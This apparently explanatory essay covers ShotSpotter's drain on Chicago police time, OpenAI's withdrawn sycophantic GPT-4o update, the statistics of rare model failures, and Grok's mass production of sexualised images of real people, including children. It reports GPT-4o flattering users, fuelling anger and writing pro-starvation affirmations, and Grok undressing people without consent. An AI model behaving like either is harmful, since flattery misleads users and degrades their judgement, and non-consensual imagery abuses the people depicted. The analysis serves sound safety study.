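A system can also work as intended and cause harm by using up something that other people need. Chicago's gunfire detector, ShotSpotter, did this with police time. The harm was partly an interaction effect, but each part of the arrangement did what the city had asked of it.

When the sensors pick up a bang, software estimates where it came from and a reviewer at the company listens to the recording. If the reviewer thought it was gunfire, Chicago's dispatchers sent officers at once, with the same priority as the most urgent 911 calls. The officers had to search within 25 metres of the estimated location for victims, witnesses and evidence, which took about 20 minutes. There were about 70 alerts a day, usually with three or more officers at each, so this took roughly 75 hours of police time daily.

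Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, measured how this affected other calls. Twelve of Chicago's 22 police districts received ShotSpotter at different times between January 2017 and May 2018, slightly later than the date Hoffmann gives. The economists could therefore compare the change in response times after a district's sensors came on with the change in districts that had no sensors at that point. For calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later, and an arrest became 9% less likely.

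An earlier and longer draft, Topper and Ferrazares (2024), covered about 3.6 million top-priority calls and found nearly the same percentages, which mean that officers set out about a minute later and arrived nearly two minutes later. Only about 3% of these calls ended in an arrest, so the drop in arrests was roughly a quarter of a percentage point. The delay may matter more for medical emergencies, where officers arrived 69 seconds later, because ambulance crews must wait for the police if a scene could be dangerous.

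The main weakness of this design is that something else might have changed in the same districts at the same time. Chicago opened new police data centres on a similar schedule, but the delays remained when the economists controlled for the centres. Arrival times were also missing for about 45% of calls, probably because officers did not report them, so the dispatch figure is more reliable. SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, says in its *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) that the claim that ShotSpotter slows emergency responses is "not true".

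Chicago switched the sensors off in September 2024, which allowed a rough test of the effect of removing them. According to UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*, responses to urgent calls unrelated to gunfire became 4.2 minutes faster in areas where the sensors had been. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that the mayor cited that figure in May 2026 as proof that the police were doing better without the system, while his administration was considering bids for a replacement.

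The 4.2-minute figure is not good evidence. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) pointed out that it compares a spring and summer with ShotSpotter to an autumn and winter without it, and Chicago gets fewer urgent calls in cold weather. The Justice Project also compared the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025. Responses became 2.36 minutes faster where there had been sensors and 1.10 minutes faster elsewhere. The difference of about 1.3 minutes is a fairer estimate and is in the same range as the delay Topper and Ferrazares found. It may still be too high, because crime was falling across the country, which would free more police time in the violent areas where the sensors had been.

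City Journal also doubts that there were enough alerts to matter much. In 2024 the police received 2,000 to 3,000 alerts a month without an accompanying 911 call, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 urgent calls. But each alert occupied several officers, and when nearly all officers are busy, a little extra work can make a queue much longer. The 2024 draft supports this explanation. ShotSpotter slowed dispatch by 27% on days when a district had fewer officers than usual, and by 14% on better-staffed days.

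### Were the alerts accurate?

ShotSpotter is an example of correct operation only if most of its alerts were for real gunfire, and people disagree about whether they were. Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and found that 9.1% led to evidence of a gun crime, according to The Hill's *ShotSpotter technology does little stop gun crime*. The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024) describes an audit that matched 13% of alerts in New York to confirmed shootings.

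SoundThinking replies in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that an alert is false only if nobody fired a gun, and that this happens 0.5% of the time. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022*, which SoundThinking commissioned, confirmed an overall accuracy of 97.69%.

The true share of alerts caused by gunfire could lie almost anywhere between the two sides' figures. Someone who fires from a car and drives off may leave no casings and no witness, so the share is probably well above 9.1%. But the company's accuracy figure is based on possible errors that police departments report. An officer who finds an empty street cannot tell whether the noise was a shot or a firework, so many false alerts would go unreported.

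Officers had to go whether an alert was real or false, so the delays do not depend on how many alerts were false, but the remedy does. Better software would send officers out less often if most alerts were false, but it might send them out more often if most were real, since residents report only about 12% of gunfire, by one estimate that Topper and Ferrazares cite.

The alerts may also have saved lives. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* cites a University of Chicago Crime Lab estimate that the system helped save about 85 gunshot victims a year in the city. Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in the number of gun victims, but this does not contradict the estimate, because officers who reach a wounded person sooner can save him without reducing the number of people shot. Northeastern University's *What does the science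 say about ShotSpotter* describes research by the criminologist Eric Piza that also found faster responses to gunfire and more evidence recovered, but not the promised arrests or fall in gun violence. Someone who studied only shootings could reasonably conclude that the system helped a little and had no drawback except its price, because the people who waited longer had called about something else.

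Chicago's police could have found the delays during the rollout. The first few districts would have shown how many alerts to expect and how long each one took, which was enough to estimate the hours taken away from other work. Dispatch records already contained the time of every call, so the police could also have compared districts with and without sensors, as the economists later did. The delays took several months to appear, so that comparison would have come too late for the first districts but perhaps not for the last. A city with officers to spare would have passed this check, but Chicago would have needed 36% more officers to eliminate the delay in arrivals, according to a rough calculation in the 2024 draft.

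## Correct operation: a ChatGPT update that users preferred

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then ran on, and withdrew the update within days because the new version agreed with people too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated going hungry, ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

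OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, a proxy for helping them, much as the hospital algorithm used spending as a proxy for need. The result was closer to correct operation than to error, because the training rewarded replies that people liked, the model produced such replies, and the people who tried it liked them. One could still call it an error, since the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for its models, discourages sycophancy.

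### How the update passed its tests

The last stage of training a model like GPT-4o is reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. OpenAI's signals cover whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. The developer must also decide how much each signal counts.

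The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

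A modest change in the weights of the reward signals can be enough to make a model more flattering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

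Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered questions about topics such as suicide and health. No release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

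The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old one. Users who had the new version seemed to like it.

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy in this update, but some were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers than to the unease of a few testers, and a week later described this as "the wrong call".

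OpenAI does not say how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, so their unease about this one may have been a less clear warning than it looks now. It is fairer to criticize the company for having no release test for sycophancy, since it had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while and had told the model in writing to avoid it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI did not announce it prominently, because it expected the change to be subtle. By Sunday staff could see from early use that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

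OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems, such as deception or personality issues, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. This last promise most closely addresses what went wrong in April, but outsiders would struggle to check whether OpenAI keeps it, because it depends on how managers weigh a tester's hunch. A sycophancy test is easier to verify, but it covers only a harm that the company has already discovered.

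### Why approval can hide the harm

Suppose Nadia skips her sister's engagement party after an argument and asks a chatbot whether she was right. One version praises her for protecting her wellbeing. Another suggests that her sister may be hurt and that a phone call would help. Nadia gives the first a thumbs-up and the second a thumbs-down. Her sister, who never sees either reply, might have rated them the other way round.

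If the chatbot had given Nadia the wrong train time, she would have found out on the platform and could have complained. But if it gives her bad advice about her sister, the two may stop speaking for a year and Nadia may still believe the advice was good, partly because the chatbot told her she was in the right. Harmful advice can therefore improve the chatbot's rating. Running the A/B test on ten times as many people would have measured their approval more precisely, but it still would not have measured the effect on the sisters' relationship.

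OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That would help with people who enjoy flattery at first but later tire of it, but not with Nadia or anyone else who stays satisfied because of the flattery.

### Experiments on flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often AI models side with people who ask for advice, and how this affects them. They tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to an earlier draft with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so any sycophancy they found in it predates the new reward signal OpenAI added in the April update.

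When people replied to general requests for advice, they endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models' average rate was 48% higher, which seems to mean 48 percentage points, because the chart shows differences from the 39% baseline. These rates count only replies that took a clear side, which fewer than a third of the typical model's replies did.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The Decoder describes one case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable"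 and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

The 51% figure shows that the models gave bad verdicts on these disputes, but it does not by itself show whether the cause was flattery or poor judgement. According to the draft, the models had to pick one of two verdicts on these posts, so a model that guessed at random would have sided with the writer about half the time.

A test like this could have revealed the problem before the release. The forum is public, and researchers had been publishing simpler tests of sycophancy, which check whether a model agrees with false statements, since at least 2023. OpenAI only had to run the old and new versions on the same posts and count how often each sided with the writer. An update that left flattery unchanged would have passed. It is uncertain how much the April version would have differed from the old one, because even the least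 sycophantic of the eleven models endorsed people far more often than human advisers did.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested the effect on users. In two, people imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the opposite.

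| | Imagined dispute, 804 people | Imagined dispute, 801 people | Own dispute, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who got flattering replies with people who got critical ones. In the live chats, the 25% difference is about one point on a seven-point scale. About 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

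Knowing that a machine wrote the reply did not protect people from the effects of flattery. In the second experiment, an AI wrote all the advice, but half the participants thought a human had written it. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less, but flattery changed judgement about as much in both groups. Whether the tone was warm or neutral made no difference to participants' judgement.

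People also preferred the flattering chatbot. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted it more, and in the live chats were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. A company that compared the two chatbots in an A/B test would have picked the flattering one, as OpenAI did. It would probably have made the same choice if it had measured whether people came back, which casts doubt on measuring long-term satisfaction as a remedy.

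The experiments' main weakness is that they had no neutral chatbot. The comparison chatbot condemned people instead of weighing both sides, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval. The live chats also had no independent verdict on who was at fault, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been correct to think they were in the right. The experiments also measured intentions after a single session, and the researchers did not check whether people later made up with their friends.

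Families have since accused OpenAI of much more serious harm. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) reports that 33 lawsuits were before a San Francisco judge in December 2026, most alleging product liability, negligence and wrongful death, and that OpenAI argues ChatGPT is a service to which product liability law does not apply. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states filed their own suits in October.

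### The arithmetic of rare failures

Flattery was common in the April version, so testing more conversations would not have helped unless somebody had measured flattery. Severe harm to a user, by contrast, may not appear in a test even when the developer knows exactly what to look for, because it happens too rarely.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply once in every 100,000 uses, and the developer tests it 10,000 times. The chance that every test goes well is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%, so the developer has only about a 10% chance of seeing the failure. If people then use the model a billion times a day, it will give about 10,000 dangerous replies daily.

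The same reasoning shows how much a developer can conclude when no test fails. If the failure rate is p, the chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n tests without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

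| Tests, all clean | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The last column shows what the test cannot rule out, and the true rate may be far lower. But the figures may also be too low, because the rule assumes that the tests resemble real use and that somebody recognises each failure. OpenAI's tests did not meet the second condition in April.

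### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one group.

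These shares are small, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put the number of weekly users at 800 million that month, as Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* noted. At that scale, they amount to about 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning and about 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania.

If 10,000 people tried a new version for a week in an A/B test, about 15 of them would show signs of suicidal planning and 7 would show signs of psychosis or mania. Even if the new version responded badly to all of them and they all complained, the average rating would hardly change. But some may not complain, because a person in a manic episode may well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that praises his plans.

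The estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Mental illness and suicidal thoughts occur in every population, so any product with 800 million users will have many users who suffer from them. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. To find out whether ChatGPT makes people worse, researchers would need to compare, for example, similar people who do and do not use it, or people who happened to receive different versions. The estimates give only a share of users in one week, so they also cannot show that ChatGPT is harmless or that it helps.

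The estimates are also uncertain because anything this rare is hard to count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector finds 400 of them and wrongly flags 300 of the other 999,500. The developer would then report 700 people, or 0.07%, and more than two in five of them would be false alarms, although the detector wrongly flagged only 0.03% of healthy users. OpenAI makes the same point about tests for rare diseases and warns that its estimates may change materially.

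Judging the product requires knowing how often ChatGPT replies badly to these people. OpenAI estimated that a recent update had cut undesirable replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it did not give the rate before or after. If one in a hundred of the 1.2 million people received a bad reply, that would be 12,000 people a week.

Developers can make up for the shortage of rare cases by collecting them on purpose. OpenAI built a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, on which its new model gave an acceptable reply 91% of the time, up from 77%. On a similar test for other mental health crises, the figure rose from 27% to 92%. Such tests take much less time than a random sample to show whether a model has improved, but they cannot give the rate of failure in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the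 company built them around cases its existing models were not yet handling well. It would therefore be wrong to multiply the remaining 9% by 1.2 million. The scoring is also uncertain, since the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. Six months earlier, its research on emotional reliance had played no part in releases.

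### Forecasting failures from small tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict failures that a test is too small to reveal. Their method relies on the variation in a model's answers to the same question. An ordinary test records one reply to each question and marks it as safe or unsafe, but a question that gets a safe reply once might get a dangerous one in 1 of 10,000 attempts. They call this rate the question's elicitation probability. A developer can estimate it by asking the question many times or, for one exact reply, calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

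Most questions have a negligible elicitation probability, and much of the danger comes from the few with the highest. A larger set of questions is likely to include one with a higher probability. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability tends to rise along a regular curve as the set grows, so they can extrapolate to sets larger than the one they tested.

Suppose, for example, that the worst of 100 questions has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴, and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 100, or 10⁻². The exponent has halved as the number of questions grew tenfold. If this continues, the worst of 10,000 questions will have a probability of 10⁻¹, or 10%, and the worst of 100,000 about 32%. A developer who had tested each of the 1,000 questions once would probably have seen no failure, but could forecast that someone would soon find a question that fails about one time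 in three.

The researchers give each question with elicitation probability p a score of −ln(−ln p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, gives some reason to expect such a line but does not guarantee it.

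To check the forecasts, they generated up to 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to predict the worst case among 90,000. Some misses were much larger, and the average error across all the settings was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores, not just the highest, did worse and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they reassure a developer who should be worried.

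Most of these experiments measured the chance of one exact sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other wording of the same dangerous answer. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies and searched them for a keyword that signaled a dangerous answer. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst question would succeed more than half the time.

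The method assumes that the test questions come from the same mix as the questions people will ask after release. This assumption fails when attackers adapt to a model's defences or ordinary users find new uses for the model. After the April episode, OpenAI said that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to an extent it had not seen a year earlier. A forecast based on the previous year's conversations would have included too few requests for such advice.

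The forecasts also depend on only ten scores, so an unlucky sample can change the slope of the line. Jones and colleagues never predicted more than about a thousand times beyond the size of their test, but going from 1,000 test questions to a billion uses a day means extending the line by a factor of a million. They expect the method to work at that scale but did not have the resources to check.

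A developer also has to define a behaviour before measuring its probability. This is fairly easy for dangerous chemistry. OpenAI could have defined sycophancy too in April 2025, since its Model Spec already discouraged it. But without a release test that scored replies for sycophancy, the company would have had no probabilities to forecast from.

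## Misuse: sexualised images made with Grok

People who misused Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, harmed others, whereas ChatGPT's flattery mostly affected its users and those close to them. In late December 2025, people began asking Grok to alter photographs that other users had posted of themselves, by removing a woman's clothes, putting her in a bikini or changing her pose. Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the photographs showed children. Elon Musk's company xAI developed and deployed Grok, and also owned and ran X, where the pictures spread.

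### From a new feature to a flood

Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, traced the images to a new Grok feature for modifying pictures. Use was fairly modest until 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reported that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before he shared it and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

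On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. Futurism pointed out that those users could still undress people in images. About a week later X barred everyone from using the account to put real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". Grok then stopped responding to most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restriction did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

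xAI did not answer the New York Times. Early coverage quoted a post by the Grok account that admitted "lapses in safeguards", but a chatbot writes most of that account's posts, so it is unclear whether anyone at the company had approved the statement. A spokesperson for X told reporters that people who prompt Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it, TechSpot reported. X also said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. When Britain began to investigate, Musk said that the country wanted to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026).

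Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened that investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. Three weeks later it set out the limits of its powers over AI chatbots under the Act. In October it began deciding whether X had broken the law, and disclosed new restrictions on Grok. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also reported findings, credited to Reuters, that Grok was still making sexualised images of people even when users said the people shown did not consent.

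On 26 January, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a case on whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the network. The case was still open in December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) called it a test of whether the EU can enforce the Act at all.

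American lawmakers were strengthening their own enforcement tools, according to Quartz's *Brussels opens a Digital Services Act investigation into X over Grok deepfakes*. In January the Senate passed a bill that would let victims sue the makers of such images, and California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, later estimated the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

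### Counting the images

The widely reported figure of three million sexualised images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches online abuse. The CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), it classified the sample with the help of AI and reviewed results by hand. An image counted as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

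The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group counted 12,995 sexualised images, or 65% of the sample. Each image in the sample represents about 231 that Grok posted, so the estimated total is 3,002,712 sexualised images. The person was probably a child in 101 of the sexualised images in the sample, which scales to an estimated 23,338.

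The sample is big, so chance could shift the larger total by only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children is based on 101 images, so chance alone leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle treats the middle of that range as its lower limit when she writes that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. She also assumes that every image the group counted meets the legal definition, although the group's criteria include swimwear.

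The CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented to the images, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, so the three million includes an unknown number of pictures that users made of themselves or of willing friends. The estimate may therefore overstate the number of abusive images on X. It also leaves out everything people made in Grok's app or on its website, so it may understate the number of abusive images Grok produced overall.

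Musk sued the CCDH in 2023 over earlier research on X (a court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January), so a reader might want a second opinion. The New York Times and the European nonprofit AI Forensics each counted independently. The Times used AI models to find women in the images and to judge whether an image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) on 5 January.

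| Who counted | Images examined | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | 65% sexualised |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% sexualised images of women |
| AI Forensics | About 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire |

The estimates use different definitions, and the New York Times counted only images of women and chose a cautious figure. Even its lower estimate was 1.8 million images in nine days.

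### The warnings before December

The first app for undressing women in photographs appeared around 2019, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Its anonymous developer withdrew the app, DeepNude, within days, saying that misuse was too likely if 500,000 people used it. More users did make misuse more likely, but the app had no purpose other than undressing women. Many imitators followed, and by May 2025 the problem was well enough known for the United States to pass a federal law against it, the Take It Down Act. The law made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them.

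There were also warnings about Grok itself. In May 2025 the technology site 404 Media reported that users were replying to women's photographs on X by asking Grok to remove the women's clothes, and that Grok was replying publicly with pictures of them in underwear or bikinis. In August xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content to Grok's image generator. A journalist at The Verge tried it that week and got a topless video of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity.

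Other developers had treated photographs of real people as a special risk for years. When OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, it did not let users upload pictures of realistic faces. It kept the ban for several months, although users told the company that they missed trying out clothes and hairstyles on themselves, and lifted it that September after improving its filters.

xAI seems to have put little effort into safety by comparison. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that two or three people made up Grok's safety team for most of 2025. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that rates technology for families, assessed Grok in January and called it "among the worst we've seen", though it was judging the chatbot's safety for teenagers and not just its images.

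Testing for this misuse before release would have been easy. An employee could have taken a few dozen ordinary photographs of consenting colleagues, typed the requests that 404 Media had described in May and counted how often Grok complied. An image editor with a working filter would have passed, so the test would have made sense even before the harm was known.

### Speed and volume

It was harder to predict how fast the images would multiply. Someone who wanted to undress a classmate with an older app had to find the app, save her photograph, upload it and often pay. On X, they only had to type one line under her picture. Everyone who read the thread then saw the image and the prompt that produced it, which showed them how to make their own. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok in its sample were replies to someone else's post.

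Observers at the time had trouble judging the scale. Indicator reported that the detection company Copyleaks looked at a stream of Grok's images on 31 December and found about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute, which Copyleaks called a conservative estimate. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that about a week later, the researcher Genevieve Oh analysed 24 hours of posts from Grok's account and counted some 6,700 suggestive or undressed images an hour, or more than 110 a minute. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because Copyleaks saw only part of the output. Probably nobody outside xAI expected millions of such images.

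X had enough reason to act even without a forecast of millions, though. If only a tenth of the 311,762 images from the quiet period were sexualised, that was about 31,000 in nine days. X held all of these images and could have sampled them on any day in December, as AI Forensics did from outside. The people harmed could also see what was happening, which makes this case very different from Nadia's quarrel with her sister. One woman found a sexualised picture of herself on 5 January and publicly told the poster to delete it.

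### Is "unforeseen" an excuse?

When an AI company says it did not foresee a harm, critics often suspect that it did not want to know, and they have a good argument. A developer that never tests for a harm can truthfully say it did not expect it. If that reduces the blame, the company has a reason not to test, and a small safety team becomes a kind of legal protection. Misuse also makes up a small share of the risks that developers list in their model cards, the documents they publish about a model's uses and limits, so outsiders often have no written prediction to hold them to.

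X's conduct fits this account fairly well. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is part of X or closely tied to it. X may dispute that reading, and the Commission has not yet ruled on it.

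A failure to foresee the harm also cannot explain what happened after it began. On 6 January, X's head of product announced record engagement on the network without mentioning the images. Two days later, the company restricted the feature to paying users instead of switching it off. In October 2026, Grok was reportedly still making such images of people who had not consented.

Developers can reply that the same function can undress a stranger or show a shopper how a coat would look on her. It is rarely clear from a request what the person wants the image for. "Put her in a red bikini" could come from a swimwear shop editing a photograph of its own model, a woman planning a holiday with her sister, or a boy who wants to humiliate a girl in his class. A filter that checks only the wording has to refuse all three or none. A strict filter would also have blocked Musk's picture of himself, which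 was a joke that harmed nobody.

That is a good argument against expecting a perfect filter, but besides the words of the request, X knew which account had posted the photograph and which was asking. A rule that let people change the clothing only in pictures they had posted themselves would have stopped most of the misuse beneath other people's photographs. It would not have affected the shop and would have restricted the joker very little. Some abusers would have saved a picture and reposted it as their own, though this takes more effort and leaves better evidence. Where users said outright that the person had not consented, X did not have to guess their intent.

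Vergnolle goes further and says that xAI "removed, or never built" Grok's guardrails for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Her evidence for the motive is thin, since no outsider has seen how the company decided to release the feature. But this kind of misuse was plainly foreseeable, and because xAI sold a "Spicy Mode", somebody there had very probably thought of it.

### Foreseeability in law

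The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably predictable human behaviour. The duty to consider such misuse falls mainly on the provider, roughly what this account calls the developer. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must assess and reduce the risks of both normal use and foreseeable misuse. The Act does not list general image editors as high-risk, so this duty did not cover the pictures Grok made in January 2026.

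The EU filled part of that gap later in the year with a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, the ban applies to a provider whose system exists to make such images. It also applies to a provider that lacks adequate safeguards if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its system's design. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that people have observed or reported. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples.

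The words "observed or reported" matter most for the excuse discussed above, because a provider might argue that it could not have predicted a use, but it still has to respond once somebody has reported it. The much narrower rule for deployers covers only those who use a system in order to make the banned material.

Many of the January pictures might still fall outside the ban. For adults, it covers images of "intimate parts" or "sexually explicit activities", and a picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini shows neither. The ban will also need enforcing. A day after it took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still reachable in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

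Negligence law, which lets an injured person sue someone who failed to take reasonable care, uses foreseeability differently from the AI Act. A judge decides after the harm whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen it, so a negligence case is more exposed to hindsight bias. The claimant must also prove that the carelessness caused damage. Under the AI Act, a regulator can act before anyone is hurt, because the test is what the system can readily produce and what safeguards it has.

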